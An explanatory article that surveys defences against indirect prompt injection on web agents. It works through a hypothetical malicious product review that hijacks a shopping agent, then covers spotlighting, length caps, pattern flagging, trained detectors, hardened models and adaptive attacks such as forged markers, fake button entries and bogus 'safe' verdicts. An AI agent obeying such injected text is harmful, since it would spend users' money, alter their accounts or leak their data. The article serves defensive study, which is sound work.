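# Limiting what a web agent can do versus filtering what it reads: defences against prompt injection from third-party pages

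## How can text on a web page take over an agent?

A web agent is a program that operates a web browser for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary words, such as finding and ordering a product, and a large language model chooses the clicks and keystrokes. A large language model is a system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some agents are built into the browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, while others, like the framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside.

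Web pages contain text written by strangers, and an agent reads it along with everything else. Prompt injection is text in such material that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the user. On the web the attack is indirect, because the attacker has no access to the agent and instead leaves the text where an agent is likely to read it, such as in a product review or a forum post. Some defences try to keep such text from influencing the model. Others assume that it sometimes will, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

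### The observe-then-act loop

Most web agents work in a loop in which they observe the page, ask the model for the next action, carry it out, and add the observation and the action to the history. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) condenses this loop into four lines of pseudocode. The model chooses the action, and the harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model, does the rest.

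Observing means turning a page into something the model can take as input. A browser parses a page's markup into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree with a node for every element, attribute and piece of text. The browser then uses the DOM to build a second tree for screen readers and similar software, as MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains. This accessibility tree is more compact and lists each element with its role (such as link), text and properties. A harness can give the model either tree, a screenshot, or some combination.

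The harness also gives each element a number. In an example from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model's input contains an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582. The model outputs "click" and that number, and the harness clicks the button. A model that works from screenshots outputs coordinates instead. The agent can also hover, type, scroll, switch tabs and open any web address, which is roughly what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. After each action, the harness captures the page again, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes.

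Two properties of this loop matter for security. First, the model receives the user's task and the strangers' text in one input, immediately before it picks an action. Second, the harness carries out that action in the user's logged-in session, so the shop's server treats the click as the user's. The harness receives little more than a command and a number. Villa and Tan (2026) note in *Prismata* that the same click command might complete a purchase, answer a stranger's review or open an advert, depending on the page.

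### Why browser security does not cover plain language

A shop page has many authors. Developers write the menus and the buy button, sellers write the listings, customers write the reviews, and advertisers fill the frames at the side. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements in which third parties appear on 92% of pages, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them. About half of websites display content they did not load themselves, because one third party loads another. Untrusted content is anything on a page that an attacker might have written, and most pages contain a lot of it.

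Browsers separate these parties by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. MDN's *Same-origin policy* defines the policy as restricting how a document or script from one origin can interact with a resource from another. A browser will display an advertiser's frame embedded in a shop's page, for example, but the policy blocks code inside the frame from reading that page. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that without such a barrier, one compromised script could expose everything in the user's browser. But the policy governs code, and an agent carries text across the boundary without using code. Iqbal observes that once a harness has flattened the page into one text or one picture, the advert and the checkout button arrive side by side, and the model has no reliable way to tell whose is whose. The policy doesn't separate a customer review from the rest of the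 shop's page, because the shop's own server delivers both.

Sites sanitise reviews and comments by removing or disabling any script that a user submits. This is the standard defence against cross-site scripting, an attack in which a stranger's code runs with the authority of the page. An instruction in plain English contains no code, so it passes through the sanitiser unchanged, and an agent that obeys it can do what the site stopped the script from doing. The remaining safeguards assume that a person is watching the screen. Browsers wait for a real click before they open a pop-up, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's address at the top.

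In a SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine treat the text purely as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent defence. They process a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one, with no inherent division between instructions and data. If that is right, prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

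Security engineers have long called this situation a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to change that file, though the user did not, and the compiler had no way to keep its own permissions separate from the user's. Hardy's remedy was to attach permissions to each file reference, so that a reference from the user would open only files the user was allowed to open.

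Like the compiler, an agent on a shop page can be tricked into misusing its authority. A reviewer cannot spend the user's money, but can write a review that gets the agent to spend it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because developers can repair a compiler, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes.

### One review, three harms

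Suppose a user asks an agent to order the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200, a task adapted from Piet and colleagues. The shop page shows a $150 pair, a buy button, the user's saved card, a link to the account settings and reviews. One review contains an instruction addressed to AI agents.

If the instruction makes the agent open the account settings and replace the user's email address with the reviewer's, this is control-flow hijacking, because the agent takes actions that were never part of the user's task. Piet and colleagues liken this to an attacker running arbitrary code on someone else's computer. If the instruction instead makes the agent ignore the budget and order a $2,000 pair, this is outcome manipulation. The agent still compares headphones and buys some, as the user wanted, and only the result is wrong. This is like an attack that changes a value inside a running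 program without adding any new instructions.

An agent might leak private data by copying the card details into a public reply to the review, which is the case Villa and Tan use, or by opening an address on the reviewer's server with the data written into it. Piet and colleagues count leaks as a form of hijacking, but leaks deserve separate treatment because they require so little power. An agent that cannot buy anything or change any setting can still leak whatever it has read if it can send one request to the outside, and nobody can retrieve the data afterwards.

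Dishonest reviews differ from injected instructions. A dozen fake positive reviews of a mediocre product may mislead the agent, but they would mislead a person too. Piet and colleagues exclude such cases, and Villa and Tan consider them the responsibility of the shop's moderators. It can be hard to distinguish lying to an agent from instructing it, and outcome manipulation is a borderline case.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the site. An ordinary user of an honest site can add a review, post or comment, but cannot create pop-ups or change the layout. A third-party script that the site loads into its own page can rewrite elements there, and the browser attributes the result to the site. If the third party has only a frame, the same-origin policy confines its code to that frame, but its text still reaches the agent. An attacker who owns the site controls everything on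 it.

Researchers often leave hostile site owners out of their tests. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out that whoever controls the fields on a checkout page can collect visitors' card numbers without injecting anything. Piet and colleagues also treat the owner as honest, as does Iqbal. This assumption is fair for data the user meant to give the site anyway, but it is less convincing when the agent is logged in elsewhere, because a hostile page can target the user's mailbox, which no form on the page could reach. Fake shops are also a problem. In a test, Comet used the user's saved card to buy a watch from one.

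### Injections on live websites

Most research on prompt injection uses attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that other people had placed on real pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for 3,963 telltale phrases and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. Many pages with such phrases are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from the crawl, or about eight for every million addresses searched.

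Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the crawl. Hosted content such as job adverts and marketplace listings accounted for 18%, and comments and posts by ordinary users, the route taken by the malicious reviewer on the shop page, for under 2%. The aims of the injections are consistent with this, though one injection can have several. The most common aim, found in 8,894 injections, was to disrupt whatever program was reading the page, typically by demanding random numbers or endless repetition. About 4,100 objected to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to make bots reveal themselves. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions. A defence that trusts the site's owner ignores four fifths of the injections in the crawl. This matters less than it seems, because most injections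 were meant to spoil an answer or turn a bot away, and hardly any to misuse an account.

The techniques were crude. Ninety-nine percent of the injections were explicit instructions to the model to drop its task for another one, and 54 templates covered 95% of all cases. About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor because they were in response headers, comments or metadata that a browser never displays, or in text the same colour as its background.

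Khodayari and colleagues tested whether these injections work by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The rate for small models reached 8% on plain text. Plain text discards the markup that would show that a passage is hidden, so the harness's choice of format affects how often injections succeed. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

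These rates are a poor guide to how well a targeted attack would work, because the injections were fixed strings not tailored to a particular task, and a model that writes a summary has no account to misuse. The counts are also a lower bound, because the search missed pages behind a login, text inside images and any wording outside the phrase list. In April 2026, Google published a scan of the same web archive. It also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI away, but malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

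### Filtering, capability removal and the worst-case test

Filtering defences mark, shorten, remove or flag suspect text without changing what the agent can do. On the shop page, a filter might put the reviews in quotation marks or delete sentences that match known attack phrases. Capability removal uses code outside the model to block an action, whatever the model outputs. For example, the harness might refuse every click on the account settings. David C advises designers to rely more on limits in code than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

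A filter stops only some attacks, so researchers measure its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They also need to know how much ordinary work the agent still gets done, and many use WebArena, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, to measure this. It has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of common kinds of site (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system). WebArena scores each task by its result, such as whether an order exists, and contains no attacker.

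WASP, a benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, plants injections in forum posts and in issues, the problem reports on a code-hosting site. Its 21 attacker goals include deleting a project and changing the user's email address. It records separately whether the injection diverted the agent and whether the agent then completed the attacker's goal. In the 2025 tests, injections diverted agents in 16 to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the goal in at most 17%, largely because they bungled the steps. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", and it can't be relied on now that agents are far more capable. WASP is also flawed in that an agent can finish one of its harmless tasks without reading the injected text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) corrects this by substituting a task in which the right reply depends on that text.

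Capability removal needs a different test, because a limit in code holds or fails however persuasive the text is. The worst-case test is to assume that the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted content, and then work out what harm could follow. David C similarly defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could result from "giving an attacker direct access" to the agent's tools. Iqbal's defence assumes that an attacker can make the model follow any instruction it reads. This assumption is more pessimistic than the measured success rates, but an attacker can keep rewriting a review until it works, and a benchmark contains only the attacks its designers thought of.

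A reviewer who takes over an ordinary agent on the shop page can do anything there that the user could do with a mouse and keyboard, including paying with the saved card. If the harness allows the agent only to open product pages and press the buy button, the reviewer can't use the account settings or the reply box, but can still choose which headphones the user pays for.

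## What do quoting, length caps and pattern flagging stop?

The simplest filters process a page's text before the model reads it. A harness can put a review in quotation marks, shorten it, search it for suspicious phrases, or delete parts of the page that visitors can't see. Each method needs a modest amount of ordinary code and works with any model. Their value depends on how much hostile text still reaches the model and influences it.

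### Quotation marks, random markers and encodings

To quote a text, the harness puts a marker before and after it and tells the model not to follow any instructions in between. On the shop page, the harness would put each review between two markers and tell the model that anything inside them is a customer's opinion. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls this method and two stronger variants "spotlighting". In datamarking, the harness also puts a special character between the words of the review, so that the whole text is marked. In encoding, it converts the review into a scheme such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits, and the model decodes it while reading.

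Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with only one keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document barely helped. Adding delimiters halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

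These attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knows the defence can do better. A reviewer who learns the closing marker can type it into the review so that the text after it appears to be outside the quotation. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against plain delimiters and suggest a new random marker for each call to the model. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*^*k*, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Simple encodings can also be exploited. If the harness uses a letter-substitution cipher, the reviewer can write gibberish that the cipher turns into a plain instruction.

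A random marker is hard to forge, but the model can still disregard it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemini 2.0 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They inserted control tokens throughout the untrusted text and told the model not to trust instructions between them. They used three automated methods to generate attacks that would make the model copy a user's passport number into a calendar event. With the marking on, attacks optimised against the undefended model succeeded in 18%, 13% and 75% of cases, rising to 82%, 65% and 82% when the same methods optimised against the marked model. The table gives the highest rate that any of the three methods reached against each defence.

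| Defence on Gemini 2.0 | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | not applicable |
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrase by a second model | 77% | 95% |
| Flagging of improbable text | 99.8% | 75% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 6% | 11% |

These tests used the bare model, without the safeguards in Google's products. The results also depend on the model, so a developer who changes models has to test spotlighting again. On the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, it had held the success rate of fixed attacks to 3% or less. Shi and colleagues found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. They expect it to be weak in Chinese and Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word.

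The warning did far better than the rest. It told the model not to reveal private information, and it came after the untrusted text, where instructions seem to have more effect. In a separate test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 98% of the time when a description of prompt injection came at the start of the prompt, but 63% when it came after the email. However, the warning forbade exactly what the attackers were trying to achieve. It would also hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to an airline, and it would not stop a review from steering the agent to $2,000 headphones.

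*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that a defence that puts examples of refusals into the prompt is narrow in the same way. Adaptive attacks beat it about 70% of the time on one type of agent, but only 47% on login pages, because its examples show an agent refusing to enter credentials.

Recent models resist prompt injection much better. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about the subject, described a 2026 challenge in which people emailed an assistant to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of rules in its prompt, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If these were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can reuse one that works. Willison gives much of the credit to the model's training,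 and warns that the result "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

### Why a database can enforce a quotation

A parameterised SQL query is safe because the database parses the command with an empty slot, such as a search for products with a given name, before it puts the customer's text into the slot. Some programs instead escape the text by adding a character before each quotation mark, so that the parser treats the mark as ordinary text. Escaping is easier to get wrong, but it can work because a parser follows exact rules about which marks close a quotation.

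A language model has no separate slot for data and no fixed rules for interpreting the markers around quoted text, so only its training determines how much weight those markers carry. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that even correct escaping can fail. The attack text imitated the structure of the data around it, using characters that a parser would treat as plain text. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 31 to 43% of attempts on JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33 to 100% on web page data.

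A user asks an agent only to summarise the reviews on a shop page. One reviewer has written a line that looks like the harness's entry for a "read more" button but carries the number of the buy button. When the model tries to open the rest of the review, the harness clicks "buy". Choi and colleagues made this attack work on three real agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. A rule against obeying quoted text does not help, because the review contains no command.

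The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that a reviewer cannot predict. The randomness protects the agent because the harness looks up each identifier in its own table, where a wrong guess matches nothing. But a random quotation marker only works if the model respects the boundary.

Models are poor at tracking where text came from, even when the markers showing its source are impossible to forge. Chat systems wrap text in role tags, which only the system can insert, to show whether it came from the user, the model or a tool such as a browser. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. The training passages were identical apart from their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags.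 When tested on text written like a user's message but tagged as a tool's output, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, so the models were in effect judging the speaker by style.

A plain statement that the next passage comes from the user had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to upload a secret file, into web pages with 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as the user's to 70% where it registered most. The classifiers covered only four mid-sized models, so the largest models may behave differently.

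Hines and colleagues expect spotlighting to reduce prompt injection without being perfectly secure. They compare it to giving control tones their own frequencies on early telephone networks, which carried the tones on the same line as the conversation. This stopped voices from triggering the tones by accident, but hobbyists could still imitate them to make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

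### Length caps

A length cap cuts untrusted text to a fixed size before the model reads it. The shop agent's harness might pass on only the first 300 characters of each review. This leaves little room for invented emergencies, long fake conversations or the strings of odd tokens that some optimisers append. The sample attacks that Shi and colleagues print all exceed 500 characters, so this cap would cut every one short.

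A length cap rules out long attacks, but short ones still fit. The most common template that Khodayari and colleagues found on live websites, with 3,504 uses, is a single sentence. Optimised attacks can also be short. Shi and colleagues started with an instruction of about 240 characters that worked on 4% of test prompts. By randomly deleting vowels and changing capitals, they raised this to 32% within 100 steps without lengthening the text. Outcome manipulation may need even less space, since a few words can name a product and claim that the user prefers it.

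An attacker can also spread an instruction over several elements. A review may have a title, a body and a reviewer's name, and one person can post several reviews. The harness joins all of these into one input. A cap on the total length would limit this, but a flood of fake reviews could then push out the honest ones. Any cap also cuts honest reviews, which may mention a broken hinge only in the last line.

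Length caps work best where genuine content is short and regular. If a field should hold a price, the harness can accept a few digits and reject everything else, which leaves no room for a sentence. Reviews are useful because people can write what they like in them, so they can't be restricted this way.

### Pattern flagging

Pattern flagging checks the page against a list of phrases or regular expressions, which are templates that match many variants of a phrase. When something matches, the harness can hide the passage, stop the agent or only record the event. PixieBrix's *Rules reference* documents a browser extension that hides matching sections of a page before an agent reads them. The extension applies the same patterns to page titles, image descriptions and structured product data, which agents read but shoppers rarely notice.

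A short list of phrases can catch many injections from careless attackers, since a few dozen templates account for nearly all the known injections on live sites. Nobody knows how many injections such a list would miss, because the search that found the known ones also used a phrase list.

A reviewer who knows about the list can reword the instruction or write it in another language. Shi and colleagues translated successful English attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation weakened 74% of them but strengthened some that had been weak, especially in Chinese. A list of English phrases would probably miss all the translated attacks. Deleting vowels, which made the short attack stronger, also defeats exact matching, as does encoding the text in base64, which capable models can decode unaided. An image of text contains no characters for a rule to match, though an agent that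 works from screenshots can read it. The fake button entry contains no suspicious phrase.

A statistical variant flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, as measured by perplexity. It suits attacks that end in random tokens. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, Shi and colleagues caught 75% of such attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the attacks written in ordinary prose. On Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks were less successful against this filter than fixed ones, as the table shows, but an attacker can use a fixed attack.

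Flagging also produces false alarms, especially on pages about prompt injection. In the web crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, 20,350 pages matched a search phrase, and more than half of them contained no real injection. That is less than one false alarm per 100,000 pages crawled, so most shoppers would never encounter one, but a security researcher's agent would encounter them all the time. To separate real injections from quoted ones, Khodayari and colleagues had to read the surrounding text and judge whether it was addressed to a machine or described an attack.

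If the harness hides a whole section when it finds a flagged phrase, an attacker can use this to hide legitimate content. A seller could post such a phrase among a rival's reviews, and the agent would no longer see the honest praise there.

### Removing what visitors cannot see

Another filter deletes content that a human visitor would never see. PixieBrix's extension removes page comments and text that is transparent, off-screen, zero-sized or the same colour as its background. It also deletes certain invisible Unicode characters that a model can still read. On the shop page, the filter would remove an instruction that a third-party script had inserted in white text on a white background.

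Most of the injections on live sites were hidden, but many would not reach a browser agent. About half of them, 7,887, were in response headers, which a server sends before the page and which are not part of the DOM. In the pages themselves, Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 injections with too little contrast to read easily, 1,860 covered by another element and 1,358 in tiny type. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss most of these even without a filter.

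A filter can't easily remove all hidden content without breaking pages. PixieBrix keeps elements set to "display: none" because collapsed menus and tabs depend on that setting. It also keeps text meant only for screen readers, which includes prices on Amazon's search pages. An attacker who controls the page's styling could use either exception. The documented list of hiding methods also omits text covered by another element.

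Stripping hidden text should help most in a harness that flattens the page to plain text, the format in which injections from live sites worked most often. The harness has to strip the text before flattening the page, because flattening removes the styling that shows what is hidden.

None of this does much about the malicious reviewer. A customer normally can't change the shop's styling or add comments to its code, so apart from invisible characters, the reviewer can only add text that everyone can see, which the filter doesn't remove. PixieBrix has a separate rule that hides all reviews on Amazon, Walmart and sites that label them in a standard way. That rule is based on who wrote the text, regardless of whether it looks suspicious, so the agent loses the honest reviews too.

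### Useful filters without a guarantee

These measures are still worth having against text that wasn't written to evade them. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on instructions meant for human readers. A review might tell other customers to return the headphones and order the newer model, and marking the review makes the agent less likely to do so. Pattern flagging also easily catches fixed strings copied across thousands of pages. A flag that only writes to a log can show a developer which sites are attacking the agent, and false alarms then take up only the time needed to read them.

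Removing hidden text and page clutter also saves money, because the model has less to process. Spotlighting adds to the expense because it roughly doubles the length of the marked text, which Shi and colleagues put at 100 to 200 extra tokens in a typical prompt. It did little to make attacks more expensive. The method that worked best against the undefended model reached its peak success rate of 100% after 4,320 queries. Against spotlighting, it peaked at 82% after 1,080.

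Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a computer-checked proof that marking alone cannot give a worst-case guarantee. The proof concerns an agent that knows a user's account number, summarises an email and can open web addresses. A function called *parse* represents which texts the model treats as instructions, and the attacker may choose it. Another function, *mark*, adds the markers and must turn different texts into different marked texts, so it can always be undone. The attacker can then choose a model that removes the marks and obeys what is left, written *parse*(*mark*⁻¹(*x*)). This agent leaks the account number just as it would without marks, whatever the marking scheme. Real models need not behave this badly, but any guarantee must assume that the model respects the marks.

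Deleting suspicious text replaces one assumption with another. Dongol's theorem for such filters requires that the model find no instruction in the filter's output, whatever the input. A list of phrases to delete cannot ensure this, because an instruction can always be worded differently. A harness could ensure it by passing on only values of a fixed kind, such as each review's star rating on the shop page. Dongol also mentions training the model to ignore instructions in data, but offers no proof that this works.

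## How well do trained detectors and hardened models hold up?

Trained detectors and hardened models are both forms of filtering. A trained detector is a model that has learned from thousands of examples to recognise pages containing an injection, so it doesn't depend on a list of phrases. Developers can also harden the agent's own model by training it to ignore injected instructions.

The best argument for detectors and hardened models is that some attacks can only be prevented by judging the text. A shopping agent has to be able to buy things, so limits on its actions will not stop a review from steering it towards a worse pair of headphones at the same price. Detectors and hardened models also work on any website without the owner's help, and users lose no features.

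### How a detector fits into the loop

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for browser agents. Perplexity has published the detector's weights. The harness labels every tool that can return text from outside, such as the one that reads a page. Each time the agent uses such a tool, the detector checks the result while the agent's model plans its next step, so most of the checking time adds no delay. The detector receives the raw page because the attacker might already have influenced a summary written by another model.

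The harness splits a long page into chunks, and one suspicious chunk is enough to flag the whole page. An instruction spread over two chunks may go undetected, since the detector checks each chunk separately. When the detector flags a page, the harness replaces it with a note about what happened, so that the agent's model can change course and inform the user. One malicious review would therefore prevent the agent from reading any of a shop page. The note leaves out the injected text because the model might otherwise obey the instruction while explaining it, or the attacker might use the agent's answer to improve the attack.

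*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that also looks at the screenshot and the user's task. At each step it outputs a short explanation, the attacker's apparent goal, the location of the injection (the HTML, the screenshot or both) and a verdict. It comes in two small versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. On one data-centre graphics processor, these took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per step, while the agents they protected took 3.6 to 12 seconds, so running the detector in parallel with the agent added no delay. BrowseSafe has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, and typically answers in under a second.

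### What the detectors catch

Zhang and colleagues generated 14,719 sample pages, modelled on 100,000 anonymised results from a browser agent with millions of users. The pages include 11 types of attack, from blunt commands to hypothetical questions and instructions in other languages. The harmless pages contain innocent elements that resemble injections, such as hidden form fields, because a detector might otherwise learn that hidden text always means an attack. Across more than 20 models, average accuracy fell from 90% on pages with none of these elements to 81% on pages with three.

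BrowseSafe caught 84% of the attacks on the 3,680 test pages. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless pages, but their published scores imply about 1.7% on the test set. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught about 80% without special training as a detector. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well but took 23 to 36 seconds. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller open detector, caught 22%.

BrowseSafe was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms. The score fell from 0.905 to 0.863 on types of attack left out of the training data, and to 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page.

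WARD was trained on far more data, with 177,585 samples from 709 web addresses and ten simulated platforms. About half of the samples are harmless. Cao and colleagues added pop-ups and banners to real pages, and planted injections in the posts, emails and product descriptions of the simulated platforms. Their six attack goals include leaking data, taking unauthorised actions and manipulating outcomes by making the agent do the user's task badly.

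On sites absent from its training data, the smaller version of the detector caught 99.6% of attacks and flagged about 0.9% of harmless samples. During ordinary WebArena tasks, it flagged 0.26% of steps. When Cao and colleagues ran it alongside a Browser Use agent on a separate benchmark, the attack success rate dropped from 77% to zero.

They also retested BrowseSafe, which caught only 19% of the attacks in WARD's test set. The comparison is partly unfair, because BrowseSafe reads only HTML and some of those attacks appear only in the screenshot. It caught 95% on a benchmark of attacks in HTML forms and none on a benchmark of pop-ups in screenshots. But it caught only 67% on WASP, even though the injected text there is in the HTML. A detector's score on its developers' own test set can therefore be a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere, and Cao and colleagues ran all of these tests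 of WARD themselves.

### Training the model to resist

Hardening a model means showing it injections during training and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, places injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they look urgent or official. Anthropic also runs detectors on all untrusted content the model reads.

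Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded, compared with 13.8% against the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the Opus 4.5 rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The new safeguards lowered the rate more than the change of model did. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

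### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Ten of them target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model.

The attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring them and keeping the best. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

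- A gradient method uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable and used it only on RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample.
- In the search method, one language model rewrites promising attacks and another rates them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
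- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing attacks by hand.

The table shows results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a simulated assistant that handles email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
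|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard was the most resistant, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The successful attacks often looked like routine office notes. Some claimed that company policy required an extra step before the assistant could finish the user's task. A detector strict enough to flag such notes would also flag genuine ones.

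MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material from the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the material as containing an instruction. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that applies only when the agent isn't summarising. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack got past Data Sentinel in every case.

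Hardened models did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search method raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, and 98% of the time against RPO.

People were the most effective attackers. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, the search method succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

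These attackers had advantages that a malicious reviewer might lack. The search method received each detector's confidence score and could try hundreds of times without anyone noticing. But anyone can download BrowseSafe or WARD and practise attacking it in private. The results also depend on the underlying model. No fixed attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but the search method succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 49% with PIGuard.

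### Automated attackers in 2026

Some newer detectors are trained on attacks aimed at them. A detector reads the same hostile page as the agent, so an attacker can address it directly, for instance by inserting a fake verdict that the page is safe. Cao and colleagues found that this lowered the detection rate of WARD's larger version to 17% in the worst case. After they trained it on 10,500 such attacks, it caught all such attacks in testing, including ones with different wording.

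They then had a language model attack WARD repeatedly, using a record of what had worked, and trained WARD on the successful attacks. With ten tries per sample, the attacker got past the smaller version in 29% of cases and the larger one in 22% before this training, and in 5.6% and 3.1% after it. The test used the same attacking program as the training, which probably makes WARD look more robust than it is. In a separate test with a different attacker, about 3% of 1,700 samples got past WARD, compared with 92% for PromptGuard, but the tasks were text jobs such as summarising and answering questions. The first test's limit of ten tries was also low. Against PIGuard, the search method needed a median of 46 queries where it succeeded, so WARD has not yet been tested against an attacker as persistent as the one in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

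Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes results from two tests by an outside security company, Gray Swan. One replays 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The other uses Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios.

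The table compares these tests with earlier figures, including those that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. "Detectors" here means safeguards added specifically against prompt injection.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success without detectors | Success with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
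| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% | not given |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Fable 5.1, competition attacks | 1 | 0.1% | not tested |
| Fable 5.1, competition attacks | 15 | 1.0% | not tested |
| Fable 5.1, Shade | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 scenarios |
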